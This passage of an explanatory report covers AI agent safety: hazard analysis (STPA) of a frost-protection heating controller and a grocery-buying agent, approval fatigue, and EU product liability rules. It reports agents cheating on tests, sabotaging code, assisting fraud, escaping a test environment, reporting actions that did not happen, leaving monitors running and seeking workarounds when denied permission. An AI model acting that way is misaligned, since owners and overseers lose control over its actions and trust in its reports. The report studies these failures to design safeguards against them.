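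An agent that recognises a problem may not act on it. Ash correctly explained that running many endless monitoring programs would waste resources and be hard to stop, then left its own two running and offered to build a larger version. The OpenClaw agents often asked their owners for detailed instructions even when told to work independently, but they did not reliably ask before the most important actions.

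The ability to repair mistakes could still matter more than a lower error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a task has 50 steps, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of an error that would spoil the result. The calculation used earlier for household commands gives a 61 per cent chance of success (0.99⁵⁰). This rises to 78 per cent if the agent catches and repairs half of its errors, and to 95 per cent if it repairs nine in ten. To repair an error, the agent has to check what actually happened, as a thermostat does when it measures the room again, and not just reread its own report. Ash could have found the supposedly deleted email by looking in the mailbox on the website.

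### The dispute over context and goals

Researchers disagree about where the main danger lies. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe analyse real incidents and argue that safety research should consider the people and institutions around a system as well as the system's departures from its designer's intent. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan also look beyond the model. They argue that a model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so much of the protection has to come from outside the model, such as from email filters. On this view, household failures are a good guide to AI because the outcome depends so much on the setting.

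Researchers who worry about misaligned goals answer that the main danger is training a model to have goals that conflict with what its developers intended. Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeking model may score well on safety tests and then behave badly where supervision is weak or absent. Training such a model to behave better may only teach it what graders check. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of misaligned goals, notes that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while mentioning them in their reasoning. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as agents.

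One way to compare the two views is to change only the context or only the model. Kouremetis kept the models and tasks the same and cut cheating by about three quarters by changing the instructions. Vaid raised it sharply by showing agents a single accepted cheat. These results support the view that context matters. But when Gray Swan kept the scenarios the same, the rate ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent depending on the model. Højmark and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of training by comparing earlier and later versions of one model. Unlike identical thermostats, which differ almost entirely because of their buildings, two agents in the same setting can behave very differently because of how their developers trained them.

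The Operator and Replit cases mainly support the emphasis on deployment. Neither shows that the agent had a hidden goal, and restrictions on purchases or database access would have prevented the harm. The user complaints also support this emphasis, since only 6.0 per cent concern reward hacking, but that share is probably too low because users notice an unwanted deletion more easily than a successful cheat.

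The July escape is evidence for both sides. The test environment had a gap, which was a deployment failure, and closing it would have protected Hugging Face. But the agents found the gap while pursuing a high score, and a different agent in the same environment might never have looked for one. The tendency to look for gaps matters more as agents improve. UK AISI has warned that cheating could have worse consequences even if it doesn't become more frequent, because more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage.

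The low cheating rates of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models can also support either conclusion. Their developers may have trained them to respect what users want, which would show that bad goals are avoidable. Or the models may have become better at recognising what testers reward. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them, but they might still recognise that they are being tested. Applying Højmark and colleagues' method to the released models would help distinguish these explanations, because it measures whether good behaviour continues when a model believes that the grader rewards something else.

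## Hazard analysis and product law for devices and agents

A spending limit can stop an agent from making a bad purchase, whether the fault lies in its goals or its surroundings, but someone has to think of the limit first. Safety engineers have methods for working out which limits a product needs before anyone uses it. Product law mostly matters after damage has occurred and someone has to pay for it.

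### Accidents without a broken part

In many traditional safety analyses, engineers consider what would happen if each part of a machine broke. This method would identify a worn relay in a thermostat, but it could miss a thermostat that works correctly and switches off the heating because a wood stove has warmed the hall. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers unsafe commands as well as broken parts.

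Her co-author John Thomas (2018) uses an aircraft accident to explain the need for this in his slides. In his account, a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw in September 1993 in a crosswind, one side first, and its wheels slid over the wet runway. Before allowing the plane to brake, its software checked for signs that it was on the ground, including 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The wheel brakes did not work for four seconds and the reverse thrusters did not work for nine, by which time the plane was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 had serious injuries. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons.

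The software had a wrong process model, which is STPA's term for a controller's internal picture of what it controls. Thomas (2013) writes in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that accidents often happen when this picture is wrong. A thermostat's process model may be only the temperature at its sensor, so sunlight on the sensor can make it wrong.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain how to carry out the analysis, which has four steps:

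1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses in bad conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what feedback returns.
3. For each command, identify the circumstances that would make it unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, and write requirements to prevent it or limit the damage.

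In the third step, analysts look for four ways a controller can go wrong. It can fail to give a command that safety requires, or give one that causes a hazard. It can also give a command too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it can stop an action too soon or continue it too long.

Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, gives the example "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd while vehicle is moving". Shifting into park is normally harmless, so the words "while vehicle is moving" are essential. They describe the deployment context, which an engineer reading only the code might ignore.

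### A heating controller in an empty winter home

Suppose a family leaves its house empty for two weeks in January. The loss to prevent is water damage, and the hazard is water freezing in the pipes. The owner's phone sends settings through the vendor's server to the controller, which switches the boiler on or off. The controller's only feedback is the temperature in the hall. The table applies the third and fourth steps to the command "heating on".

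| Problem | Unsafe behaviour | One possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing command | The heating stays off while the pipes approach freezing | A faulty update has drained the controller's battery |
| Harmful command | The heating comes on after a pipe has frozen and split | The owner sees the low temperature in the app and turns up the heat, which melts the ice and lets the water out |
| Wrong time | The heating comes on after a pipe in an outside wall has frozen | The hall cools more slowly than the wall |
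| Wrong duration | The heating stops before the pipes are warm | The sensor is too close to a radiator |

These lead to four requirements, in which the temperatures are assumptions:

1. A mechanical frost switch, which needs no software, turns the heating on when the coldest pipe falls to 5 °C and off at 8 °C. It works in parallel with the controller, like the backup thermostat suggested earlier.
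2. A separate alarm with its own battery and mobile connection calls a neighbour if the pipe falls to 3 °C. The alarm company also calls if it has received no signal for a day.
3. A spring-loaded valve shuts off the water supply at 1 °C and stays shut until somebody has inspected the pipes.
4. The controller rejects remote settings below 7 °C unless the owner has confirmed that the pipes are empty.

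The frost switch also protects against causes that nobody has listed. A flat battery, a server outage and a mistaken command from a former tenant all leave the heating off, and the switch reacts to the cold pipe in each case. It can't help if the boiler breaks or the electricity fails, which is why the house also needs the alarm and the valve. The new parts need the same analysis. A frost switch that sticks in the "on" position could heat an empty house until spring, so it needs a cut-out that turns the heating off at, say, 25 °C.

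The first step may also suggest a cheaper solution. Because the hazard is freezing water, the family could drain the pipes before leaving.

### An AI agent that buys groceries

The same method works on an agent that can order a household's food. The possible losses are wasted money, a missing necessity and food that makes somebody ill. The command to examine is "place the order".

| Problem | Unsafe behaviour | One possible cause |
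|---|---|---|
| Missing command | The agent orders no baby formula, and the family runs out | The checkout fails, but the agent reports success |
| Harmful command | It buys something when the owner only wanted a price | It treats permission to fill the basket as permission to pay |
| Wrong time or order | It pays before checking the ingredients against a child's allergies | It chooses its own order of steps |
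| Wrong duration | It repeats an order that has already gone through | The shop's confirmation arrives late |

The following requirements do not depend on the agent's good judgement. The amounts and times are assumptions.

1. The agent pays with a card that declines anything above $60 per order or $150 per week, including fees.
2. An ordinary program holds each order for 30 minutes and sends the owner the full list and total. One tap cancels it.
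3. After each attempt, the program reads the shop's own order record and tells the owner what it contains. The agent cannot try again until the program has confirmed that no order exists.
4. The program rejects products whose listed ingredients include the child's allergens.

The $60 cap would not have stopped Operator's $31.43 egg order, but the cancellation window probably would have, because the reviewer saw the alert on his phone within minutes. An order would still go through if the owner was asleep and missed the alert, but the cap limits how much that can cost. Checking the shop's record catches false reports of success because it doesn't rely on the agent's own statement.

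### Published analyses of AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to language models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) analyses a system in which models call other software. It uses a checklist to consider whether each command could be missing, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, prolonged or stopped early. The commands include a data scientist modifying the model, so the analysis also covers the people who maintain the system. The researchers found language models effective at working through the checklist and suggesting problems for people to review.

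*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model for safety analysis. The hazards it found include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed with unresolved validation errors, and a tampered system description that influences the result. Each hazard led to a safety requirement.

Others have used STPA on more serious risks. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) looks for ways that an untrusted agent inside an AI company could leak its code. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) turns each hazard into a requirement that the system not enter a particular state, and adds rules for what to do if it does. All this work shows that STPA can identify plausible hazards for AI systems. To show that it prevents accidents, researchers would need to compare systems built with and without it.

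### Limiting permissions and outcomes

The main objection to using STPA on an agent is that nobody can list its actions in advance. Even a conventional system with 5 components and 20 commands can have 80 unsafe commands and 320 ways for them to lead to a loss, in an example from *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). Reviewing those 320 scenarios would take 80 hours at an assumed 15 minutes each. An agent with 90 tools can combine them in billions of ways, and a tool call that is harmless after one conversation may be disastrous after another.

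The usual reply is that designers can limit the agent's permissions and the consequences of its actions without predicting how it will act. The card's weekly limit holds whether the agent misreads a page, obeys a stranger or does something nobody imagined. To set such limits, designers still have to list the possible losses, but that list is much shorter than a list of possible actions.

Limits on single actions are weaker than limits on the total result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines how permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. If the card declined a $150 order but had no weekly limit, the agent could place three $50 orders instead. This concern is realistic. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents commonly look for another way when denied permission. That persistence is useful when the agent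 finds a way to finish without reading a private file, but harmful when the owner objected to the whole purchase and not just to one method of payment.

Caps work best for harms that software can count, such as money spent or files deleted, and less well for email. An agent allowed to email a shop about a late delivery can include the owner's medical history, and no simple cap distinguishes that message from a harmless one. The designer can keep medical records away from the agent, but then it can't book a doctor's appointment.

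All limits make an agent less useful. A $150 weekly cap blocks the shopping for a birthday party, and a 30-minute delay is a nuisance when a feverish child needs medicine. An allergen filter that relies on incomplete product data may reject safe food. If the household exceeds the cap in five weeks of the year and each exception takes three minutes to approve, the cap costs 15 minutes a year. That is cheap insurance. Approving each of the agent's actions is much more expensive. With 40 tool calls per order, one order a week and five seconds per approval, the owner would spend almost three hours a year answering 2,080 requests. (All the figures in this example are assumptions.)

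### Why people stop reading approval requests

Those 2,080 requests would also provide less protection than one might expect from so many. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and a programmer receives 50 a day. A harmful request then arrives about once every 20 days, on average. People learn to approve everything without reading it because doing so is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. A tool designed to treat repeated approval as a sign of trust and ask less often may therefore be responding to exhaustion.

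*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the action had been approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, it might show a short command to run a setup script without revealing what the script would do to the user's files. These reports don't provide a failure rate, but they show that users may switch off a safeguard the product includes.

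*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents rely heavily on asking the user, and that often the only alternative is another language model that reviews actions automatically, over which users may have little or no control. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that approving a whole plan at once reduces the number of requests. However, a short plan such as "restock the kitchen" leaves out the details that might worry the owner.

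Designers can instead require approval only for actions that are hard to undo or very damaging, as suggested earlier for voice assistants. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then automatically allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. For the grocery agent, the gate could block changes to the delivery address, allow searches and ordinary orders, and require approval for anything above the cap. Someone still has to sort the actions into these categories correctly. An approval request should also state the consequence, such as "Spend $140, leaving $10 for this week."

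### The EU's new product liability rules

When these safeguards fail, European consumers may soon find it easier to claim compensation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers must pay for certain kinds of damage caused by a defective product even if they were not careless. The claimant has to show that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it.

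The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The date in the original text was 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May. Products already on the market generally remain under the old rules.

All 27 member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which takes effect on 9 December. If a state misses the deadline, a customer generally cannot sue a company directly under the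 directive, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

Under the new rules, a manufacturer that can still change a device through software remains responsible for defects it introduces that way. It can therefore be liable for a thermostat that was safe when sold but that an update made defective two years later. The rules exempt free software developed outside any business, which could leave the user of a hobbyist's agent with nobody to sue.

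Proving a software defect is hard for someone whose only evidence is a failed thermostat and water damage. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose relevant evidence. They will also be able to presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Disclosure orders might produce logs like those Amazon's engineers checked after the Portland recording.

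Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. According to Reed Smith, Finland plans to exclude this defence and Germany plans to keep it. The courts have yet to decide whether an AI company could use it by arguing that nobody could have predicted a particular mistake by its agent. A company that knows its model sometimes invents details would have trouble claiming that such a defect was undiscoverable.

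A separate AI liability directive will not fill the gaps for now, because the European Commission withdrew its 2022 proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, while centre-right members argued that Europe already had enough regulation.

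### Which harms would qualify

All the failures described so far happened before the new rules, and nearly all happened outside the EU. The table covers what would happen if similar failures affected new products in the EU.

| Harm | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| Pipes burst after a thermostat fails | Yes for the floors, but not for the thermostat itself |
| Food spoils after a refrigerator update | Possibly, if a court considers the refrigerator unsafe and not merely useless |
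| A child is hurt following an assistant's suggestion | Injury qualifies, but it is unclear whether bad advice makes the software defective |
| A speaker sends out a private conversation | Not for the loss of privacy alone, though medically recognised psychological harm qualifies |
| An agent destroys family photographs | Yes, for the loss of private data |
| An agent destroys a company's database | No, because the data are professional |
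| An agent buys unwanted eggs, or a program overcharges | No, because the loss is only financial |
| A hot bed ruins a night's sleep, or a repair takes hours on the telephone | No |

The chart *EU Product Liability Directive 101* notes that the directive removes the old €500 minimum for property damage claims. In the refrigerator case, most families could not have claimed under the old rules, because few lose €500 of food at once.

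Other laws may help where the directive does not. European data protection law allows compensation for some privacy violations, and a customer can demand a refund for an incorrect bill. Compensation for financial losses caused by agents is less certain. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the resulting losses. A spending cap is therefore more important, because the owner may be unable to recover the money from anyone. Lost time is the most common harm from these failures and the least likely to be compensated.

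### Security reports and software recalls

Liability law depends on someone suing after the damage, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report some problems much sooner. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect the security of their connected products, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Technical requirements for the products themselves follow in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

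These reporting duties concern security, so they fit a hacked door lock better than a thermostat with a flat battery. A bug that drains batteries with no attacker involved might not have to be reported, even if it left thousands of homes cold. The reports also do not automatically become public, so they may do little to fill the gaps in incident databases.

In the United States, a recall can require owners to install software. In December 2022, Samsung recalled about 663,500 washing machines that could short-circuit and overheat (WOGX, *Samsung recalling over 663,000 top-load washing machines over fire hazard*, 2022). The US safety regulator, the CPSC, told owners to check whether their machine had the new software and, if not, to stop using it until it did (*Samsung Recalls Top Load Washing Machines Due to Fire Hazard*). Machines with an internet connection downloaded the repair automatically.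 Owners of models without Wi-Fi had to ask Samsung for a free plug-in device.

Samsung called this the first home appliance recall with a repair delivered over the internet. Such a repair is far quicker than sending a technician to every house, but a repaired washer looks the same as a dangerous one, and owners who never connected theirs may not know they need to act. The machine must also still be able to install software, which some of Samsung's refrigerators apparently could not do in 2026. A recall only repairs, replaces or refunds the product, so an owner whose laundry room had already burned would have to seek compensation separately, from an insurer or in court.
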